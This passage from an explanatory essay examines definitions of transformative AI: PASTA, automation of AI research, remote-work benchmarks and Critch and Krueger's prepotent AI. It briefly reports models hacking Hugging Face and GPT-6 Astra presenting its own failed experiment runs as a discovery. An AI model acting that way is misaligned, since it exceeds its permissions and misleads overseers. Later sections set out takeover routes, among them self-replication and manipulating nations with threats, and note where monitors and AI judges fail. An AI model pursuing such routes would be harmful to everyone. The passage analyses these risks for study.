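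The assumption that L grows in proportion to A is more plausible for some kinds of research than for others. If A is the efficiency of AI software, doubling it might let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. But a better cancer drug adds AI researchers only indirectly, by making society richer.

### Why the last tenth of the work matters

The equation treats research as a single kind of labour, but a research project consists of many tasks, and the slow ones can hold up the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 days of work, and AI does 90 of them 20 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 4.5, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 14.5 days:

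speed-up = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/20) = 1 / 0.145 ≈ 6.9

Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 10 days of human work, so the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of 10. A researcher could start other projects while waiting for the AI, but each would also need 10 days of human time, so the limit stays the same.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude now produces so much code that human review time has become the constraint.

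The calculation shows why it matters that PASTA does *all* the human work. With AI that works 20 times faster than people, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% raises the speed-up from 6.9 to about 17, and full automation raises it to 20. With AI that works 1,000 times faster, the three figures are about 10, 91 and 1,000. The faster the AI, the more the last few tasks that still need a person limit the speed-up. Even full automation removes only the limit set by human labour. Cells still take time to grow, and experiments on AI still need computers.

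### Does the definition imply a large speed-up?

The commenter who criticised Karnofsky's definitions of transformative AI had a similar complaint about PASTA. Cotra's definition at least gives a number, but Karnofsky's phrase "speed up" could mean a marginal improvement or several orders of magnitude, and the critic thought he sometimes assumed the larger one. Full automation might come gradually, with growth much like today's. By the standards of earlier scientists, machines already do most of the work of science, including calculations, simulations and illustrations, and this has not caused an explosion. Going from 90% to 99% automation might also take years.

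Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make scientific progress dramatically faster than it has ever been. He did not consider this self-evident or tightly proved. His reasons were the feedback loop, projections of growth if the supply of minds no longer limited it, and how transformative particular technologies that might result could be.

The critic is right about the definition, which doesn't require λ + φ to exceed 1. The past is weaker evidence, because as long as people do an essential part of the work, the speed-up will be modest by Amdahl's law, however much of the rest is automated. The lack of an explosion so far therefore doesn't show what would happen if machines did all of it. But a gradual transition is quite possible. If the automated share of the work took ten years to rise from 90% to 99%, with AI 20 times as fast as people, research would speed up by about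 9% a year, and increasingly difficult problems could offset some of this. Karnofsky's conclusion needs a premise about how adding researchers affects research, which isn't part of the definition of PASTA.

### The case for broad automation

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett accept that a technology that automated all research and development (R&D), and did nothing else, would probably raise annual economic growth by at least a few percentage points. But they argue that AI capable of automating R&D would be more valuable for doing ordinary jobs, which would account for most of its effect on growth.

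Erdil and Barnett base their argument on the sources of past growth. Between 1988 and 2022, labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that research by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this. Erdil and Barnett estimate that private and public research together contributed about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of knowledge. The US economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. Firms that do research don't capture all of its benefits, which further reduces their incentive to use AI for research.

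One reply is that these figures understate the importance of research, because its benefits spread far beyond the firms that pay for it. Erdil and Barnett consider an extreme version in which research explains all the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't. On their reading of the estimates, a 1% increase in research spending would then raise output by about 0.3%, compared with about 0.6% for a 1% increase in labour.

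These figures describe small changes in an economy where researchers are scarce, while PASTA would enormously increase one input. Erdil and Barnett reply that other inputs would then run short. They think that if software research needed only researchers' effort, AI that improved its own software might have about an even chance of setting off a runaway loop on a fixed stock of computers. But software research probably also needs data from experiments, which require computing power.

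How soon the shortage would stop the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. No good estimate exists for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett use an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. For example, if researchers and experiments have equal weight in a standard production function with this elasticity, even an unlimited number of researchers would raise research output only by a factor of 2^(0.7/0.3), or about 5. Erdil and Barnett conclude that an elasticity this low would end a loop driven by software alone before it had improved efficiency tenfold. There would be no such ceiling if the elasticity were 1 or more, but they consider this unlikely for AI research, though they can't rule it out.

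They also dispute that PASTA would be much narrower than AGI. They judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six of the 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. The other tasks include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. They then had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it classified much of the work as requiring physical presence or complex use of computers. They infer that AI able to do all of a researcher's job could already do most other jobs, and that waves of automation would disrupt the wider economy before scientific progress sped up sharply.

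This is a good objection to PASTA in its full sense, because "all of the human activities" includes laboratory work. It is weaker against the automation of AI research, which people mostly do at computers. The most profitable use of AI also need not be the most dangerous, since a laboratory that used AI to design a new weapon might account for a tiny share of the economy. But if Erdil and Barnett are right about the order of events, the public will have plenty of warning.

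### How much AI research had AI taken over by 2026?

The available measurements cover AI research, which is only a small part of what PASTA would have to do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index of how much of the company's own AI research Claude performs, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

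*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 model-development tasks drawn from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. Anthropic sorted the tasks into a hierarchy whose most detailed tier had 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and separate Claude evaluators assigned the levels. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method for this, and that having AI evaluate AI's work carries a risk.

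The index also doesn't measure speed. Suppose 26% of research time had gone into the tasks that Claude now leads, and these tasks now took no time. Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, since supervision takes time. The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much Claude improved. If many tasks were just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest improvement could move them across it.

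In early September, OpenAI published its own update on automating research. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI said there that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI had reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This growth shows how much its researchers use AI, but it doesn't measure how much faster their research goes.

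Direct estimates of the speed-up come mostly from self-reports, several of which Cunningham and colleagues collect. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic staff reported about four times for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Such reports are unreliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from these surveys. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. The same objection applies to anyone who treats PASTA as the point to start worrying, since a sixfold speed-up is possible while people still do a tenth of the work.

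Outsiders have had limited success in checking these claims. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

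### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI's contribution is already large enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up without any more human researchers or training compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from more efficient algorithms) > 1

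The return to research is λ/(1−φ) in the notation used above. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, a combined measure of researchers and the computing they use. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the estimate is about 1. This is almost exactly on the boundary, λ + φ = 1, because when φ is less than 1, λ/(1−φ) exceeds 1 only if λ + φ does.

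The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time effective computing power grows by a factor of about 2.7. If the return to research is 1, acceleration can sustain itself when each additional point raises research productivity by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

The actual increase seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. If the benefit has since reached the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, each point has added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. But 9% is also an average, and they think recent improvements in AI have probably helped research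 more than earlier ones did. A loop that has been too weak on average since 2025 could therefore have become stronger over that period.

In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They discuss several reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing power, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

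A shortage of computing power for experiments could well limit how much AI speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. AI may also speed up only the parts of research with little room left for improvement. Software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for instance, can only become twice as efficient. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such obstacles will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding more agents and computing produces more and more repetition.

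Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, since it is easy to check whether an algorithm runs faster and hard to check many other kinds of work. AI could therefore fully automate AI research but fall short of PASTA, because people would still have to do much of the biology and engineering. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, even full automation of AI research is not inevitable, and AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without human help.

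### The premises that PASTA supplies

The premise that PASTA will arrive is more definite than the premise that transformative AI will, because PASTA is defined by the work that systems must be able to do. It is also harder to satisfy if "all" in the definition includes laboratory work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI *could* automate at the same cost as people from research that it has automated. PASTA requires only the ability, so whether the systems would be used remains an open question, since a government could forbid automated research or companies could keep their scientists.

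The premise about use becomes easier to defend, however. A technology for doing office work has to spread through thousands of firms before it changes the economy, but a few companies could run PASTA on their own computers and produce inventions with worldwide consequences. AI developers also have a stronger motive to automate research than Erdil and Barnett's figures for the whole economy suggest, because doing so would improve the AI they sell.

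The definition implies nothing about aims. Karnofsky says only that PASTA systems *could* have objectives of their own, depending on the details, and he bases this on how developers train AI. Training by trial and error rewards results and leaves developers knowing little about how a system achieves them. He imagines a system that is rewarded whenever it gains control of more electric power, because this often accompanies advances in technology. The system might come to pursue electric power for its own sake, and nobody would notice the difference until it was very capable. This argument would apply equally to a system trained the same way for another task, so the premise about aims comes from the training method. Whether PASTA would need to consist of agents at all is a separate dispute.

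PASTA gives some support to the premise about control if the feedback loop is strong. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a sudden increase in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. Large numbers of AI agents are also harder to supervise. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, but only about 50 high-priority cases a week reached a human reviewer. People may still be in control of such a system, but their control depends on how well the monitors work.

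The premise about harm also gets some support, because AI that could invent almost anything could presumably invent weapons. Karnofsky mentions biological weapons and robot armies that could wipe out humanity. In one of his scenarios, PASTA systems manipulate people into using these weapons for the systems' own ends. In another, people use the weapons for their own purposes, so a catastrophe could happen without misaligned AI.

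## What would AI able to do most remote work show?

PASTA concerns research, which few people do for a living. A broader definition covers AI that could do most of the jobs people do through a computer, at or below the cost of a skilled person. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, popularised the idea in *Situational Awareness* as the "drop-in remote worker". "Drop-in" means that a firm could give the system an employee's work without first redesigning the firm's procedures. Aschenbrenner thought that three improvements could turn chatbots into such workers: taking in enough material to learn a job as a new employee does, reasoning about a problem for longer, and having full use of a computer.

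Aschenbrenner built on the idea of an AI remote worker to argue that automating AI research alone would speed it up enormously, according to *Situational Awareness Summarized*. He also argued that after a few more years of growth in computing power, developers could run as many as 100 million human-equivalent copies of such an AI.

The idea has since spread to safety policies, benchmarks and economics. For example, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt quoted a threshold for AI that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only" researcher when he criticised a change to Anthropic's security requirements. That threshold is much more specific than "most remote work" because it specifies an occupation, a level of experience and a degree of automation.

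Remote-work AI is defined by what it can do, but the definition has more economic content than a test of cognitive ability because it refers to work that people already pay for and sets a maximum price. One would still need to estimate separately how much would change if firms used the AI.

### Which jobs, and at what price?

The best-known estimate of how much work people can do remotely was made during the 2020 pandemic by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. According to an Epoch AI article on automating remote work, they examined nearly 1,000 occupations in a US government database and ruled out those with signs that people couldn't do them from home, such as working outdoors every day or hardly ever using email. They concluded that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid about 46% of all wages.

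AI that could do "most" of these jobs might therefore be able to do only about 19% of all US jobs. Even if it could do every job that can be done remotely, it would fall short of the paid-work route in Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which requires most jobs or over half of wages. It would probably fall further short worldwide, since many people work on farms and in factories.

Counting tasks instead of jobs also changes the figures. Epoch AI had GPT-4o classify the tasks in the same database and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. Epoch AI suggests that the pandemic had lowered people's standards for what they could do adequately from home. Given these percentages, an AI system able to do most remote tasks might do part of many jobs but all of only a few.

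Whether an AI system can do work "at or below the cost of a skilled person" also depends on whether the cost includes supervision and mistakes. Suppose a person charges $200 for a report and using an AI system costs $50, plus $100 for a manager's time to check the AI's report. The AI's report then costs $150. If half its reports are so bad that a person must rewrite them, the average cost rises to $50 + $100 + 0.5 × $200 = $250, which is more than the person charges.

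The comparison also depends on which worker is chosen. A system might write better reports than a new graduate but worse ones than someone with 14 years of experience, though both are skilled and they charge very different prices.

### Two tests of remote work

In 2025, two groups of researchers published benchmarks that made these choices differently. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI on whole freelance projects. They bought examples of past work, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and selected 240 projects. Each has a client's brief, any files needed for the work, and the product a professional made. One project was to create a 3D model and animations of a pair of earbuds. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less.

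Three judges compare each AI product with the professional's. The AI succeeds if most of them think that its product is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. The best of the first six systems, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. These projects accounted for 1.2% of the total pay, so weighting projects by price would have roughly halved Manus's score. The judges rated 46% of the AI products as poor and 36% as incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

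Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is not much evidence that the judges were right, because two judges who each accepted 2.5% of products at random would agree about 95% of the time. The actual judges may still have been right, since many of the failures were obvious.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *GDPval*, used shorter assignments from a wider range of professions. From the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, they chose 44 well-paid occupations in which people do most of their work digitally. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, other experts in the same occupation compared AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They judged Claude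 Opus 4.1's work to be as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | past freelance projects | tasks that professionals wrote for the test |
| Average time for a person | 28.9 hours | 7 hours |
| Typical products | images, video, audio, 3D models | reports, spreadsheets, slides |
| Best score at launch | 2.5% (Manus) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
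| Later score | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, by February 2026) |

The Remote Labor Index score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. All of these results predate GPT-6 Astra. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is partly due to better models, but the Center for AI Safety also gave the systems more help. It let each one work for up to 24 hours with over 30 professional applications, and had a second AI criticise the work so that the first could revise it.

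The testers also increased the budget. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a limit of $30 per project in the original tests, whereas Fable 5 had $150. If Fable 5 had spent the whole budget every time, each successful project would have cost about $950 in computing ($150 / 0.158), compared with the $633 that freelancers charged on average. A client could pay much less per successful project by giving the AI only the kinds of project it is good at, but would need to know in advance which those were.

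The GDPval score of 74% comes from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with professionals and tied 14%, so it won more than twice as often as it lost. OpenAI has since built an internal second version of GDPval with longer workflows from real projects. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this second version.

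### Why the scores differ so much

Taken alone, the GDPval results might suggest that AI could already do most remote work, and the Remote Labor Index results that it could do very little. Both sets of results can be right, because the benchmarks cover different work. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues needed products that judges could inspect in a web browser, so they excluded some types of software development and ended up with many visual projects. Over half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and most of the products are ordinary office documents. AI has generally been better at text than at images and 3D models.

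Brand and Burnham also thought that the freelance projects might be harder because they take people longer. But the Center for AI Safety later found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. AI could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it couldn't do some jobs that take people much less time, such as transcribing music. These results come from only one benchmark, but they suggest that the type of work matters more than its length.

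The judges' instructions also differ. On GDPval, experts choose the product they prefer, while on the Remote Labor Index the product must also be good enough for a client to accept. A person can prefer one of two reports without being willing to pay for either. GDPval's comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because Grok's responses sometimes included its name.

Neither benchmark covers a whole job. Both leave out work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues and provide the necessary information at the start. Patwardhan and colleagues found that AI did worse on GDPval when they gave it less context. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even if AI scored very high, workers would delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, rather than being replaced entirely. In another article, Epoch AI points out that GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval while AI's effects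 on the economy remained small. This could be because the tasks are too unlike real jobs, because firms are slow to adopt AI, or both.

A smaller test was closer to ordinary employment. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The models had to find the relevant context and use the organisation's tools.

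Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because they would have rejected or revised every product if an employee had submitted it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment so badly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then treated these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

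The test probably understates AI's ability slightly, because Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do. But removing one simple task can't explain why the models failed the rest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including those two, and found that none met the standard for an employee. By late 2026, AI could do many remote tasks well, but these tests give little reason to think that it could do most remote jobs without help.

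### One capability, very different effects

Suppose that AI does become able to do all remote work, and that firms use it widely enough to make remote work 100 times more abundant. The amount of physical work stays the same. How much the economy would grow depends on the elasticity of substitution between remote and physical work. Economists often use this production function:

Y = [0.4 · R^ρ + 0.6 · N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

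Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of other work, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. R and N both start at 1, so Y does too. The number 0.4 is the weight of remote work in output, which is roughly its share of US wages on Dingel and Neiman's estimate. If R rises to 100 and N stays at 1:

- With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and Y = 1 / (0.4/100 + 0.6) ≈ 1.7.
- With σ = 1, the function becomes Y = R^0.4 · N^0.6, so Y = 100^0.4 ≈ 6.3.
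- With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and Y = (0.4 × 10 + 0.6)² ≈ 21.

The table also shows what would happen if remote work became 1,000 times more abundant, and how fast the economy would grow if the hundredfold increase took ten years.

| Elasticity | Output, 100 times the remote work | Output, 1,000 times the remote work | Growth per year, 100 times over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5% |
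| 1 | 6.3 | 16 | 20% |
| 2 | 21 | 176 | 36% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, physical work quickly becomes the bottleneck. A hospital with unlimited free administrators still needs nurses, and after a certain point more administrators make almost no difference. Output can never exceed 1/0.6 (about 1.7) times its original level, however many AI workers there are. With an elasticity of 2, the hospital could replace much of the nurses' work with work that AI can do, such as monitoring patients remotely.

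The AI is the same in every row. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would fall far short of Cotra's threshold for transformative AI (growth of 20% or 30% a year). It would roughly meet the threshold with an elasticity of 1 and exceed it with an elasticity of 2. Testing the AI could not settle which elasticity is right, because the elasticity is a property of the rest of the economy.

Epoch AI's article uses the same function, with a weight of 0.34 for remote work. It estimates that automating this work would double the US economy if the elasticity were 0.5, and make it more than ten times as large if the elasticity were 10. If either change took a decade, annual growth would exceed 7% in the cautious case and 25% in the optimistic one. Epoch AI considers the optimistic case more likely.

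The cautious estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the table, even though remote work has a smaller weight, because Epoch AI assumes that half of the people AI displaces move to physical jobs. If nobody moved, the formula would give at most 1/0.66, or about 1.5. If half of them move, the amount of physical work rises by about a quarter, and output reaches about 1.9 times its original level. Much of this growth therefore depends on whether former office workers can do jobs such as building or nursing well.

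Epoch AI bases its optimism mainly on evidence from the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, but output fell by only about 9%, partly because millions of people stopped working. This suggests that remote work can replace in-person work quite easily. Epoch AI also cites a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour. Most were between 1 and 3, but the true value might be closer to 4, because researchers seem to have published low estimates more readily.

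The pandemic is weak evidence for an elasticity as high as 10. As Epoch AI acknowledges, many office workers may have had jobs they could always have done from home, in which case they changed where they worked but not the kind of work they did. Nurses and warehouse workers also kept going to work, so the pandemic doesn't show how well the economy would function with far more remote work and no more physical work. Epoch AI replies that if so many jobs were already suitable for remote work, automating them would have a large effect anyway. This supports a higher weight for remote work, but with a low elasticity, even a weight of 0.6 would limit output to 2.5 times its original level.

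Estimates for the next few years can be far smaller, because AI may automate only part of this work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models AI automating a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030. In the most modest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, which is for the automation of all remote work, whenever that happens.

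### From remote work to risk

Remote-work AI could be dangerous even in an economy that grew by only 5% a year, partly because a developer could run as many copies of a system as its computers allowed. Epoch AI thinks that making remote work 100 to 1,000 times more abundant might involve tens of billions of digital workers. Unlike a fault in a human employee, which usually affects one job, a fault in a widely used model could affect every copy at once.

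People use computers to pay suppliers, manage investments and run networks, and an AI system that took over their jobs would also need their passwords and some authority to spend money. A misaligned system would therefore already have access from its employer and wouldn't have to break in. Firms would plausibly use AI that met the definition in this way, since they could save money by replacing staff, but the definition doesn't establish how quickly they would do so.

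The definition doesn't show that any of the systems would be misaligned. A system could meet it by doing what each client requested and then stopping, without the ambitions or life outside the job that the word "worker" suggests. Long projects require it to plan, though, which gives it more opportunity to pursue a goal nobody intended. The comparison with a human worker might also encourage developers to make AI more independent than most of the work requires.

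Employers could in principle close a system's accounts as easily as they dismiss a remote employee. But they would first have to notice that something was wrong, and checking work on this scale would probably require more AI. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products, whereas human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't match its crude 3D model. To detect the mismatch, a judge had to open and inspect the 3D model, which AI judges could not do reliably. People could check a sample of the work themselves, but the more they checked, the less they would save by using AI.

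Remote-work AI also cannot do physical work. It could order equipment and pay people to install it, but it would need their cooperation, and people would still run the power stations and chip factories it relied on. This dependence would give people a way to resist, especially if the elasticity is low and their work is hard to replace. It would help less against a cyberattack on a hospital or a campaign to mislead officials, because an AI system could carry out either through a computer.

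## What is prepotent AI, and how much does its definition assume?

Prepotent AI is AI that people could not stop, unlike remote-work AI, which would still depend on them. Critch and Krueger (2020) introduced the term in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of 29 technical research directions that might help humanity survive advanced AI. To keep the idea useful however the technology developed, they count any collection of automated decision-making units as an AI system, whether people would call it a tool, an agent or a society of machines. They say they are not trying to show that a catastrophe is likely.

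### The two clauses

An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions:

- At least as impactful as humanity: the effects would be at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- Unstoppable to humanity: no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if all of them suddenly agreed that it should end. Changing the form of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

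Prepotent AI is defined by the effects it would have if deployed. A system can therefore be prepotent while it is still in a laboratory, and the premise that people will use it needs a separate argument. Cotra's definition of transformative AI is also conditional, but it assumes the system is used wherever that would be profitable, whereas a single deployment by one careless company could be enough for prepotent AI.

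Critch illustrates the second clause in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He imagines an AI that sells solar panels door to door so cheaply that fossil fuels become almost unnecessary and countries depend less on one another for energy. Such an AI might well be transformative, but people could stop it by agreeing not to answer the door.

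The condition about agreement makes the second clause hard to meet. People often fail to stop something because they disagree about whether to stop it, and an AI that survived only for this reason would not be prepotent. Critch thinks people could still stop climate change in this sense, and could probably even give up electricity, though with great difficulty. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, by contrast, treat electricity as practically irreversible because of what people would lose by removing it.

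The definition sets no limit on how much harm stopping the AI may cause. If switching off an AI that ran the world's farms would starve half the population, it is debatable whether people would be able to stop it. This matters because Critch considers this kind of dependence a major way AI could become unstoppable. The web page for Critch and Krueger's report describes prepotent AI more loosely, as "impossible or very difficult" to turn off. That would cover cases like this, but it refers to the machine instead of its effects. If an AI released an engineered plague, people might easily turn off the machine but be unable to stop the plague.

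### Three routes to prepotence

Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI is probably physically possible, since there is no reason evolution should have made humans unbeatable at controlling their environment. They describe three abilities that might be enough to make an AI prepotent.

The first is technological autonomy, the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals in independent research and engineering. This is more demanding than PASTA, which might only match people. A technologically autonomous system could build other prepotent systems, or it could expand its own activities until people were as helpless as other animals are against human industry. Critch imagines a factory that, unlike remote-work AI, would be self-sufficient, because it builds more factories, invents its own materials, runs its own mines and defends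 itself with nuclear weapons.

An AI could also copy itself and use up the Earth's resources too quickly for civilisation to respond. Critch and Krueger compare this to a virus that takes apart a large organism's cells to make more copies of itself, killing the organism as a side effect. The virus can do this without being generally more intelligent than its host, because it only has to solve the narrow problem of getting past the immune system.

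The remaining ability, social acumen, would let an AI manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger point out that one man's speeches did much to bring about the Holocaust. In Critch's scenario, an AI wins public office and negotiates agreements between countries that make its plans very hard to oppose. Whenever people try to organise against it, it uses threats and offers to divide them again.

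The virus example shows that something without general intelligence can destroy a much more intelligent opponent. It is weaker evidence that a narrow AI could defeat a civilisation. Unlike an immune system, people can close airports and design vaccines, and an AI that understood none of this would have to spread fast enough to overcome these defences. Critch finds rapid replication less plausible than technological autonomy, though he has no strong view. Technological autonomy seems to require very broad ability, and a system that outperformed the world's scientists and engineers would count as AGI under many definitions.

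An AI that gains power through social acumen doesn't always fit the definition. If it stayed in power by keeping people divided about *whether* to stop it, it would fail the second clause, which concerns what people could do if they all agreed. It would be prepotent only if people couldn't stop it even when they all wanted to, perhaps because it kept disrupting their plans or already controlled their weapons.

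The web page for the report also calls prepotence "weaker than human-level AI, AGI, or superintelligence". In logic, one property is weaker than another if everything with the second also has the first. Prepotence isn't weaker than AGI in this sense, since Chen and colleagues classify current language models as AGI and people can still switch those models off. The examples better support the claim that AI could become prepotent without any of these kinds of intelligence.

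The relationship with superintelligence is less clear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and he argues that it would probably be unstoppable. Critch and Krueger object that his arguments seem to assume something close to a rational agent, an assumption they would rather avoid. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post about the interview, asks whether a superintelligence that was not prepotent is a meaningful idea. It seems to be, because a system could have every skill in Bostrom's definition and still do nothing unless someone asked it a question, though people might come to depend on its answers.

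### Transformative, prepotent and unsurvivable AI

Critch and Krueger treat prepotent AI as a kind of transformative AI, because the first clause of their definition roughly matches Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI. They call a smaller category of prepotent AI "unsurvivable", meaning that its deployment would create conditions in which the human species could not survive. Any unsurvivable AI is prepotent, since people who could stop the change could also survive it.

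| Kind of AI deployed | What follows | What people might still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative | a very significant global transformation | stop or reverse it |
| Prepotent | a transformation that nobody can stop or reverse | channel or direct it |
| Unsurvivable | conditions in which humanity cannot survive | nothing that would prevent extinction |

A "deployment event" for each kind of AI occurs when someone deploys AI of that kind, or when AI already in use becomes that kind. If all three events happen, they must follow the table's order, though two or more could happen at once. The second event is one candidate for Kokotajlo's point of no return, but that point could also come earlier.

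Critch and Krueger give an example of a system that becomes prepotent after deployment. One group deploys a powerful AI to manage the development of machine-learning software online. The AI is not prepotent at first because it lacks an important ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm, which the AI finds and uses to acquire that ability. The AI becomes prepotent, although neither group built a prepotent system on its own.

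A deployed system can become unsurvivable without changing. A war between people might destroy so much of their wealth, or their ability to cooperate, that they could no longer control or survive an AI they had previously managed. Prepotence therefore depends on how strong people are as well as on the system, so no test of the system alone could establish it.

The three categories fit inside one another only if all the terms are read the same way. If "transformative" refers to actual effects, a prepotent system that nobody has deployed is not yet transformative. Some definitions of transformative AI are closer to prepotence than Open Philanthropy's is. *Components of Strategic Clarity*, part of a draft report on AI governance, requires "extreme and practically irreversible effects" on the long-term path of society. This is still weaker than Critch and Krueger's second clause, because people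 may be unable to undo a change but still able to stop it from going further.

### What "misaligned" means here

Critch and Krueger call unsurvivable AI "misaligned prepotent AI", or MPAI. They use human survival to distinguish prepotent AI that is misaligned from prepotent AI that is just not very well aligned. Critch defends this choice by arguing that people disagree about what it would mean to align AI with everyone's values at once, but are much more likely to agree about whether AI has caused human extinction, which almost all of them want to avoid.

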